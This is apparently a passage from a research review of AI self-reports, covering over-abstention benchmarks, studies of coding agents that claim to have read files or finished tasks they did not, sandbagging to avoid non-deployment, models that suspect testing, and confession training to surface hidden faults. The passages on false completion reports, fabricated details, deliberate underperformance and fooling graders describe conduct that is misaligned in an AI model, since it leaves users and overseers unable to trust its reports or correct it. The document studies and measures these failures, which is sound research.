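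Aletheia was less reliable here mainly because it could solve a much smaller share of the problems. If every proof it withheld would have been wrong, its Erdős run produced 625 failures, and the filter let through 137 of them, or 22%. On First Proof, the two versions together had 11 failures and let through three, or 27%. That figure could be from 20% to 33%, depending on how one counts the misread problem and the disputed proof. The filter may therefore have let through about the same share of failures in both cases.

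Aletheia got about 9% of the Erdős problems right, compared with 45% of its attempts on First Proof. If 9 of 100 proofs are correct, a filter that passes every correct proof and 22% of wrong ones will pass 9 correct proofs and 20 wrong ones, a precision of 31%. With 45 correct proofs, the same filter will pass all 45 and 12 wrong ones, a precision of 79%. The rest of the difference between Aletheia's headline results came from the human choice between two versions.

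These are rough estimates from only ten First Proof problems, and they don't show whether the agent had improved or the problems were more suitable. Feng and colleagues credit better base models and changes to the agent, which would raise the share of correct proofs. But the First Proof organisers had already proved every result they asked for, while some Erdős conjectures may have no known proof.

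The 50 valid but unintended solutions came instead from misread or misstated problems. Aletheia didn't have the website's list of conventions, so it often chose the wrong meaning of a technical term, such as "convolution", which has two. In other cases the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. A verifier that interprets the problem the same way will accept such a proof, and so will a formal proof checker if it receives the same faulty statement. Feng and colleagues found that checking the intended meaning and searching the literature took longer than any other part of the work.

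Self-filtering still saved a lot of reading. Checking all 700 responses would have meant reading about 54 for each of the 13 meaningful results, compared with about 16 after filtering. The team didn't have enough experts to grade the 488 responses the filter removed, so no one knows how many of them were good solutions.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts after an internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. The number of problems left out doesn't help estimate how many of the unverified manuscripts are right, because Aletheia declined 70% of the Erdős problems and most of its remaining answers were still wrong.

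### Useful answers withheld

Declining loses a useful answer only if the model would have been right. *KGHaluBench* reports that GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, GPT-5-Mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%, and presents this as over-abstention. A high rate alone doesn't establish that a model declines too often, since GPT-5-mini would have been wrong on most of the questions it declined on SimpleQA. Running a model once with permission to decline and once without gives a direct estimate of how many correct answers are lost.

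*Know2Guess* (2026) mixes answerable questions with ones on which a model should abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained on all the questions it should have, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B abstained on 94% of the questions it should have and only 3.6% of the answerable ones, so a model can usually abstain when it should without declining many answerable questions. Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions that called for it.

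*Know2Guess* calls every abstention on an answerable question unnecessary, but a model may not know the answer to an answerable question. Mistral answered 44% of these questions correctly and declined under 4%. On the remaining half or so, it neither succeeded nor abstained. Some of Qwen's "unnecessary" abstentions may have prevented errors of this kind, which would have helped users who would otherwise have relied on a false answer.

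The losses also fall unevenly across subjects. Results on AA-Omniscience varied enough by subject that Artificial Analysis recommended choosing a model for its intended use rather than by its overall score. Training can make the unevenness worse. R-Tuning on factual questions led one model to decline 91% of grade-school mathematics problems. A single confidence threshold also produces uneven losses if calibration differs between subjects. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA was underconfident on CommonsenseQA and overconfident on SimpleQA, so a threshold low enough to keep its correct CommonsenseQA answers would let through more errors on SimpleQA.

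A bare "I don't know" also leaves the user with nothing to act on. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model explain where to find reliable information when it declines to answer. When Aletheia returned "No solution found" on First Proof, a mathematician couldn't see which approaches the agent had tried or where they had failed.

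## How often models report work they did not do

Falsely reporting finished work is a different kind of error from giving a wrong birthday, which a model usually does because it doesn't know the right one. A coding agent is a model that works in steps, opening files, running commands and editing code, and a transcript records each step. The agent normally has that transcript available when it writes its report. If it claims to have read a file it never opened, the transcript shows that the claim is false, so more knowledge of the world wouldn't correct the mistake.

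*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines *overclaiming* as asserting an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. A reader needs only the agent's tool records to identify an overclaim, but must compare a statement with the world or a source text to identify a hallucination. The definition does not depend on intent or the quality of the work, so an agent can overclaim about a good result or report a failure accurately.

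### Reviews of files that agents never opened

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench from five review tasks, each requiring a one-page brief. They planted defects in the files to see what an incomplete review would miss.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the security of a cloud configuration | 100 | 1 |
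| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next two weeks or so of work from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

The prompts didn't encourage cheating and instructed agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The files for every task fitted within the proprietary models' context windows, so lack of space can't explain why those models left files unread.

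To measure which files an agent had read, the researchers listed the lines that appeared in only one file. An agent *touched* a file if a tool used by the agent or its helpers returned at least one of that file's unique lines, even in a search result. Seeing only the filename did not count. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete review with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or explicitly claimed to have covered everything. When the researchers repeated this judgement eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the incomplete reviews. The judge was therefore consistent, but people might still disagree with its verdicts.

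Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. They explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues count both as misleading, for a total of 80.4% of incomplete reviews. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete: admitted gap | Incomplete: gap unmentioned | Incomplete: claimed full coverage |
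|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
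| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete reviews. The ranking depends heavily on whether leaving a gap unmentioned counts as misleading. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of explicit false claims, but it left the gap unmentioned in two thirds of its incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, and it had the lowest overall misleading rate, at 59%. GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96%.

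Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed full coverage about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Some false claims also went uncounted because the definition of touching a file was lenient. In one run, for example, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs and reported having read them all, but it had seen only 57% of the lines.

### What incomplete reviews missed

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that touched every file.

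| Review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap unmentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, admitted gap | 76.8% |

Unread files explain much of the difference. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, but only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. But a user who learns that an agent read 74 of 240 proofs knows that the rest still need checking, while a user who is falsely told that it read them all has no reason to check.

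Agents can cover more files by giving parts of the work to *subagents*, separate model sessions that report back to the main agent. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of subagents in 1,200 further runs with the three Claude and three GPT models, forbidding them in half of the runs and requiring them in the other half. The last row of the table combines the two rows above it.

| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
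|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Requiring subagents reduced the number of misleading reviews from 276 to 183 because agents completed more reviews. But it also reduced the number of times agents admitted that a review was incomplete from 66 to 12, so a user with an incomplete review was less likely to be told. The remaining incomplete reviews may also have been incomplete in different ways. For example, a main agent might not notice that a subagent had skipped a file.

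### Reports in real software projects

Developers also rely on agents' reports when agents change code. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers chose to share from public software projects. They looked for cases where a user challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. By comparing the claims with the work records, they could classify 339 of these claims from 258 cases.

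| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Declaring a task done when a required part is missing |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Counting 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Presenting a possible cause as an established one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Using an old version's health check as evidence for a new one |

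The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong in two categories. In one case of overstated success, an agent had to update a proposed change to a project. It merged the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy, so the proposed change stayed the same.

The 69.3% figure covers only claims that users noticed and agents admitted, so it doesn't measure how often reports contain false claims. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. Their definition is broader than overclaiming because it includes any claim that the records contradict or fail to support. It also includes technical mistakes, such as when an agent announced that it had fixed a missing database table without noticing that its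 new code discarded every command for creating one.

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6).

Since the evidence is usually in the transcript, another model can check a report before anyone relies on it. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim with the preceding transcript. It found 87% of the claims they had labeled unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%. These figures may be somewhat too high, since they acknowledge that their labels could share errors with the detector.

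### Apparent success on tasks that are hard to check

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI safety, proposed an explanation for such reports in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he found that the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check. He calls this *apparent-success-seeking* because the models seem to aim at looking successful, possibly at the expense of other goals.

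For example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had converted the program, the model acknowledged that it hadn't.

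He suspects that the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that graders can't judge well. Suppose a model completes a task in 30% of its attempts, and the grader reads only the report and gives one point if the task appears complete. A model that admits its failures averages 0.3 points, while a model that always claims success averages 1. Even if the grader catches 60% of the false claims and gives them zero, always claiming success averages 0.58. Guessing scores better than answering "I don't know" for the same reason.

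Smyth and colleagues consider this explanation plausible and suggest another. If the training tasks were easy enough for models to do everything they reported, training would never distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on longer or more tedious tasks. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it didn't vary how the models were trained.

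Most replies accept Greenblatt's observations but disagree about what they mean. In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company argues that the behaviour comes from learned habits rather than strategy. The employee considers it less dangerous than scheming because it is easier to detect and models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt largely agrees, though he is less sure that models never deliberately hide mistakes.

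Another participant objected with an example from Anthropic's documentation. A version of Claude Mythos Preview had never started a subtask, but when a user asked why the subtask was taking so long, the model made up technical details. Someone pointed out in reply that the examples came from various versions of the model, and that Anthropic had seen no clear cases of such cover-ups in the final version.

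One reader of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* objects that Greenblatt understates the problem by attributing it to something like subconscious drives, since the same behaviour would result if models were doing their best to produce whatever training would reward. Another reader compares the models to employees who get promoted by seeming more competent than they are, and suggests that the problem may be easier to fix in AI than in an organisation. Wei Dai worries more about innocent errors in AI safety research. A model that tries hard but lacks the ability could produce solutions that look good to people and to the model itself, and these errors would be harder to notice than overselling.

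Users also disagree about which models oversell their work most. One reply called Claude much worse than GPT. On OverclaimBench, the Claude models made explicit false claims in 65% of their incomplete reviews, compared with 48% for the GPT models. But if reviews that didn't mention what was left undone also count as misleading, the figures are 73% for Claude and 94% for GPT. Users may notice an explicit false claim more easily than an unmentioned gap.

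Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable work. But he expected similar behaviour to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking a result may be almost as hard as producing it.

### Borderline cases

A report can mislead by leaving out a gap in the work, even when every statement in it is true. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. It had, but compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents, and the model never opened 85 files. The user had asked about the scope of the review and could easily conclude that the agent had read every file. The statement is therefore misleading, though it isn't an overclaim, because nothing in the record contradicts it. The omission is harder to fault when a user asks only for the most serious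 risks, because a good reviewer might reasonably read selectively.

An agent can also present an inference as though a test had confirmed it. An agent in Yang and colleagues' sample rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup. The plugin passed a test with a simulated version of the program it connects to, and the agent assured the user that it would now start without hanging. It hung again on the user's next attempt. The test hadn't covered startup in the actual program, so the evidence didn't support the assurance, and Yang and colleagues count it as unfaithful. Under the stricter definition of overclaiming, the assurance was an overconfident prediction. It would have been an overclaim if the agent had said it tested startup in the actual program. An accurate report would have given the test result and added that startup still needed checking.

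Whether an agent overstates the evidence when it passes on a subagent's claim can depend on what the subagent wrote. In another case, a subagent suggested that one component *might* be failing to carry sound. The main agent had that uncertain wording in its own record but reported as fact that the component carried no sound, so it overstated the evidence. If the subagent had falsely claimed to have tested the component, the main agent could have repeated the claim sincerely, and only the subagent's transcript would have contradicted it. OverclaimBench counts what the subagents read as well as what the main agent read, so it measures whether the report is accurate for the system as a whole. An agent can avoid the problem by checking the claim or attributing it to the subagent. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 did both, identifying the part of the review that a subagent had done and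 checking the main findings itself.

### Intent and ordinary use

These studies can't show whether a model intended to mislead. A model might write "I read all 240 files" to deceive the user, or because reviews often contain such a sentence. Greenblatt found that models usually admitted unfinished work as soon as he asked, which suggests they could have reported it earlier. But his question may have prompted them to check the transcript for the first time. OverclaimBench included no such questions. Just before the agent writes its report, researchers could test for intent more directly by asking it neutrally which files it has opened, then comparing its answer with the report. The MASK benchmark identifies lies in a similar way.

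A model may overlook evidence that is in its context. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof containing an error and asked it to sign off on the proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that it may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. If so, the claim to have checked every line was false, but the approval could have been sincere.

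The studies also don't give a rate for ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to make thorough review difficult, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Yang and colleagues' sample is closer to everyday work, but it comes from early adopters with public projects and may miss sessions whose results developers abandoned. Many sessions in companies' private code would involve different tools and release procedures. Greenblatt's experience is even less typical, because he often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He expects much less overselling when a developer works closely with an agent on standard programming tasks.

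## Training a model to admit what went wrong

An agent that leaves work unfinished can admit this in its answer to the user or in a confession, the separate report introduced earlier. Training the agent to admit it in the answer must reward an admission more than a false claim of success, while confession training does not change the answer's reward.

### Rewarding admission in the answer

A grader often can't tell whether a model has failed, so it can't reliably reward admissions of failure. Impossible tasks avoid this problem. If a developer removes a file that a task depends on, or asks for a program that can't exist, any claim of success is false, so the grader can reward an admission of failure without checking the model's work.

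Suppose a developer mixes impossible tasks with ordinary ones. Saying "this can't be done" earns a reward of 1 on an impossible task and 0 on an ordinary one. Claiming success earns 0 on an impossible task, and on an ordinary one it earns 1 with probability s, the chance that the grader accepts the work. If the model estimates a probability i that a task is impossible, saying it can't be done earns i on average and claiming success earns (1 − i)s. If s is 0.5, saying it can't be done earns more when i is above one third.

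This reward teaches a model to recognise tasks that no one could do. It doesn't directly teach the model to admit failure on ordinary tasks, where a false claim of success can still earn more than an admission. The developer can hope that the habit of admitting failure carries over to ordinary tasks. Rewarding admissions on those tasks would risk abstention collapse.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) compares GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, with the earlier reasoning model o3.

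| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers about images missing from the prompt | 86.7% | 9% |
| Deceptive responses in conversations typical of ChatGPT use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

GPT-5 was also less deceptive than o3 on impossible coding tasks. But the two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much any one change in training contributed. The rate of deception fell almost tenfold when images were missing and by a little over half in typical conversations, where most requests are presumably possible. Noticing a missing image is also much easier than noticing a gap in a long piece of work.

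### Later models

The improvement didn't hold steadily in later models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined several of them before release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3 but still submitted falsified measurements to auditors in some tests. Deception was substantially more common when the prompt told the model that only its goal mattered. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, sometimes pretended to have completed tasks or denied what it had done earlier.

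OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes Apollo's results on a programming task that can't be completed. GPT-5.5 lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, both older models. Apollo saw no deceptive actions from GPT-5.5 on its other tests of covert behaviour, but this test is the closest to a false report of finished work.

On prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found that some kinds of deception were more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 and others less common. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi reads the published chart as showing that the newer model presented partial answers as complete and invented tool results much less often, but gave overconfident answers more often. When OpenAI replayed coding sessions from its own staff, GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own. Nearly all the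 problems in that test were of low severity.

A low rate of misbehaviour in a test may also mean that the model suspected it was being tested. Apollo found clear signs of this suspicion in GPT-5.5's written output in 22.1% of alignment test samples, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), another organisation that tests AI models, said that the incidents OpenAI had reported to it included a higher rate of attempts to deceive or to get round restrictions. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer such problems, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

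### How a confession works

A false claim of success and an honest admission compete for the same reward when both belong to the main answer. A confession removes that competition. The procedure, as set out in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), has four steps:

1. The model answers the user's request, and training scores the answer as usual, for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
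2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer rather than the user, asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have met and assesses whether it met each one. It also lists uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model, the judge, scores the report on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered. This score affects only the training of the report.

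If a model tricks the grader of a coding task and then admits it, the model still keeps its full marks, so the trick goes unpunished. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, but they don't prevent it.

The judge reads the request, the answer and the report, and decides whether the report's account is convincing. This doesn't require knowing whether the answer really broke an instruction. If developers had that information, they could penalise the answer directly. The researchers didn't show the judge the model's written reasoning, because including it didn't seem to help much and because they wanted a method that would still work if future models reasoned in a form people couldn't read.

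The judge doesn't need an answer key, so Barak and colleagues propose adding confessions to every task used to train a model with reinforcement learning. The model would then practise honest reporting on ordinary work as well as in special safety exercises.

### How often the model confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on scenarios that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from those in its training. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news article about the research, describes 12 evaluations. They covered following instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safety rules, giving accurate facts and completing an impossible task (writing a script that took essentially no time to run). In 11 of them, when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time.

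OpenAI's headline figure is a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged over its evaluations. This is the share of all responses in which the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it. The rate therefore depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. A model that misbehaved in 5% of its responses and never confessed would have a rate of 5%, which is almost as low.

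The article's combined results for five tests of hallucination allow a closer look.

| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The shares add up to 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed to hallucinating in about 21% of the responses where it hadn't, and roughly one confession in five was false.

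False confessions would matter more in ordinary use, where most responses are fine. If a model with the same rates hallucinated in 20 of 1,000 responses, it would correctly confess to about 19 of them and falsely confess in about 203 others. Only about one confession in 12 would point to a real hallucination. The false-confession rate may well be lower on ordinary requests than on tests designed to cause trouble, but a developer would need to measure it on ordinary requests before relying on confessions to detect hallucinations.

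Some of this honesty was present before the training. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the original model already reported good behaviour or didn't mention the fault. When the model had misbehaved, training improved its confessions: it more often stated that the bad behaviour had made it fail an objective, and less often wrote that it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

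Confessions appeared to get worse with training on one evaluation, though, which tests for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. In this test, the model is told that developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. The judge can't see that motive in the answer and would find it harder to confirm than the wrong answers themselves.

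### Is honesty the easiest way to earn the reward?

The judge can make mistakes, so a model might learn to fool it just as it learns to fool the grader of the main answer. Barak and colleagues accept this risk but argue that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the judge's reward.

In their example, a model can solve a programming problem properly 10% of the time, while a trick passes the tests 50% of the time, so training on the answer favours the trick. In the report, the model can then deny or admit using the trick. If the judge accepts a denial 50% of the time, admitting gets more reward as long as the judge accepts the admission more often than that. That seems likely, because the model can show how the trick works and the judge only has to check that one point. To reject a denial, the judge would have to search the whole answer for the fault.

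OpenAI tested the argument by using a deliberately weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, as in the letter described earlier. During training, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers, so the judge's scores rose while the true success rate fell. But its confessions improved, and by the end it admitted to nearly all of its failures, even though the judge of the confessions was just as weak.

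This is good evidence that a poor judge doesn't necessarily lead to dishonest reports. But word counts are a favorable test case because, although the judge counted badly, an error was easy to confirm once a report identified a sentence with the wrong number of words. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an honest admission is hard to check.

### When a false report could earn more

The argument fails whenever the judge is more likely to accept a false report than a true one. In the online discussion of the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues, one participant describes a model that tampers with a measurement in a way that people would struggle to notice. When asked to confess, the model reports that everything is fine, as a human reviewer would after looking at the doctored measurement. Checking that report is as hard as checking the original work.

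Other participants compare this with eliciting latent knowledge, the research problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody else can check. One of them distinguishes random errors in a reward, which may cancel out over many examples, from a consistent bias. The bias arises because a model that predicts what the reviewer would conclude always earns the reward, even when the reviewer can't see the fault, while a model that reports the truth may lose it when the reviewer can't confirm the report. Further training would then strengthen the habit of predicting the reviewer's conclusion.

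The researchers reply that this would require a model to predict almost perfectly what it could get away with. If it sometimes misjudges, admitting the fault is safer, because it can supply evidence that the judge will almost certainly accept. They are also exploring ways to give the judge more computing time than the model it judges. The reply is plausible for obvious cheating, because current models can usually show that they cheated. It is weaker for work that even experts struggle to assess, because the judge may not find the fault even with extra computing time.

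Another participant suggests planting subtle opportunities to cheat in the training tasks. The developers would know about them, so they could reward a model for reporting cheats that a judge would otherwise miss. The critic who raised the tampering example answers that the model might recognise the planted cases, or might not carry the lesson over to other cases. A test on planted cheats couldn't fully settle this, because it would measure honesty only about faults the developers had already thought of.

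A model can also hide a serious fault by confessing to minor ones. In the same critic's hypothetical example, a judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some complicated tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the report as inaccurate. The model does better by leaving out the tampering and listing a few small issues, unless the penalty for a discovered omission is more than 50 times the loss from a misunderstood explanation.

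The critic proposes a bonus based on the severity of the worst fault the model accurately confesses. The researchers say they are using a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. They point out that a model can flag a difficult judgement even when it doesn't know the right decision, so flagging could become a habit. But a heavy penalty for omissions also encourages the model to list doubtful faults, and about a fifth of its confessions on the hallucination tests were already false.

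None of these measures helps when the model doesn't know that it made a mistake. In OpenAI's tests, almost all missed confessions came from confusion rather than deception. That is reassuring, but it means confessions miss many of the errors that users most need to know about. A model that overrates its own proofs, as models did on the USA olympiad, could sincerely report that it had proved the theorem as instructed. If the judge can't find the error either, training will reward the mistaken report.

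A model might also behave differently when it is confident that it isn't in training. The researchers hope that honesty in confessions could become a reflex, much as a model could learn to write an exclamation mark after every "apple". They suggest that a model with this reflex might still try to get around it by adding misleading material to its own context before the confession. They say they don't yet know how to prevent that, but would consider it progress if a model had to resort to it.

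OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with limited computing power and data. All these confession results come from its own models, so they don't show whether the method would work as well on models trained differently.

### Can a model see more than its reader?

A model's confession might be more accurate than an outside reader's report because the model has the same weights that produced the answer and can draw on the internal activations from that process, including information it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues suggest that this could help, but they hadn't tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's.

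They compared confessions with a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. In many cases, a monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions improved its results in some cases. The comparison was partly unfair to confessions, because several tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer instead of whether the model had done something wrong. The fixed format of a confession is also a drawback, because a model may answer every question on the form honestly and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about, while its reasoning might reveal it.

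Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested more directly whether models know how they behave. They define *self-modelling* as a model's ability to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether changing a prompt would change its answer. The researchers run the model several times with each version of the prompt, separately ask it for its prediction, and compare that prediction with its actual behaviour.

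Even strong models can make mistakes when predicting their own behavior. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school mathematics problem whose answer was 623. After researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. When asked whether the addition would change their answers, both models said no. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would call a function from a list of common built-in functions. Only one of its five sampled programs did.

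Accuracy alone can exaggerate this ability. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure *skill*, the improvement over a simple rule based only on how often the model behaves in a certain way. More capable models didn't always have more skill. Some smaller models beat several stronger ones at predicting whether an edit would change the answer.

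To train self-modelling, the researchers used questions from roughly 100 datasets. Another language model proposed edits to each prompt, and the target model answered both versions, which showed whether the edit had an effect. These results became the correct answers to the self-modelling questions. This procedure needs no human labels and, unlike a confession judge, checks each report against the model's actual behaviour.

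Reinforcement learning on a mixture of these questions raised overall skill in three models from different developers, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. It also worked on smaller and larger Qwen3 models. Learning one type of question often helped with others, though unevenly. Training by imitation transferred poorly, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards didn't fix this. In a harder version, models had to predict how an edit would affect a longer conversation. Training on this version alone improved the general skill of Llama and GPT-OSS but reduced Qwen's.

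The researchers then asked models to predict each other's behaviour, similar to the comparison suggested earlier for stated confidence. Models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. A self-prediction advantage did appear between Qwen and GPT-OSS on questions about how often an edit would change the answer. Overall, a predictor's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

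A model can therefore learn to report its behaviour more accurately without gaining any special access to its own workings. That is enough for some purposes, because a user cares whether the report is right, not how the model produced it. But this possibility weakens one reason to prefer a model's own account to that of a capable outside reader, such as the detector that checked coding agents' reports against their transcripts.

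Training a model to predict its behaviour also doesn't fully train it to admit failure. Most of the questions are about what the model would do in a short text exchange, and none are about whether it finished a long piece of work. In early trials, using the reports to improve prompts or search for weaknesses helped only a little. Zeng and colleagues recommend checking even trained self-reports against behaviour before acting on them, because an unreliable report can be worse than none.

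## How a model's self-reports enter its own training

Zeng and colleagues advise checking a model's self-reports before acting on them. This is hard to do in self-training, where an automated procedure acts on thousands of reports that no person reads. A report can affect training in three ways. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 coding tasks. Its developer could use the model's reports as a *filter*, training the next version only on the attempts that the model reported as successful. The developer could instead use them as a *reward*, asking the model how sure it is of each attempt and training it to make the confident attempts more likely. Or the model could test several ways of training a better coding model and write up the results. The write-up is a *record*, and it shapes the next model if the developer follows its recommendation.

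Self-improvement doesn't have to depend on a model's self-reports. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an automated, repeated process in which the outputs of earlier rounds help produce better training signals for later ones. This definition allows a separate verifier or teacher model to judge the outputs.

### Keeping the attempts a model calls successful

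Let p be the share of attempts that are correct. Suppose the model claims success on every correct attempt and on a share f of the wrong ones, and the developer keeps only the attempts with a claim of success. The share of kept attempts that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If p is 0.3, then 300 of 1,000 attempts are correct and 700 are wrong. At f = 0.8, the filter keeps all 300 correct attempts and 560 wrong ones, so about 35% of the training data are correct.

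| Correct before filtering (p) | Wrong attempts claimed as successes (f) | Correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 35% |
| 30% | 10% | 81% |
| 5% | 80% | 6% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |

The same self-reports give fairly clean training data when 30% of the model's attempts are correct (p = 0.3), but mostly wrong data on harder problems, where only 5% are (p = 0.05). On those problems the model makes 19 wrong attempts for every correct one, so a filter that removes nine tenths of the wrong attempts (f = 0.1) still leaves almost two for every correct one.

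Self-reports therefore need to be more accurate on harder problems. If a developer wants 90% of the kept data to be correct, a model that solves half of its problems can falsely claim success on at most one in 9 of its wrong attempts. The limit falls to one in 171 for a model that solves 5%, and to one in 891 for a model that solves 1%. Greenblatt's observation that models oversell their work mostly on large or difficult tasks suggests that the rate of false claims may also rise as the solve rate falls.

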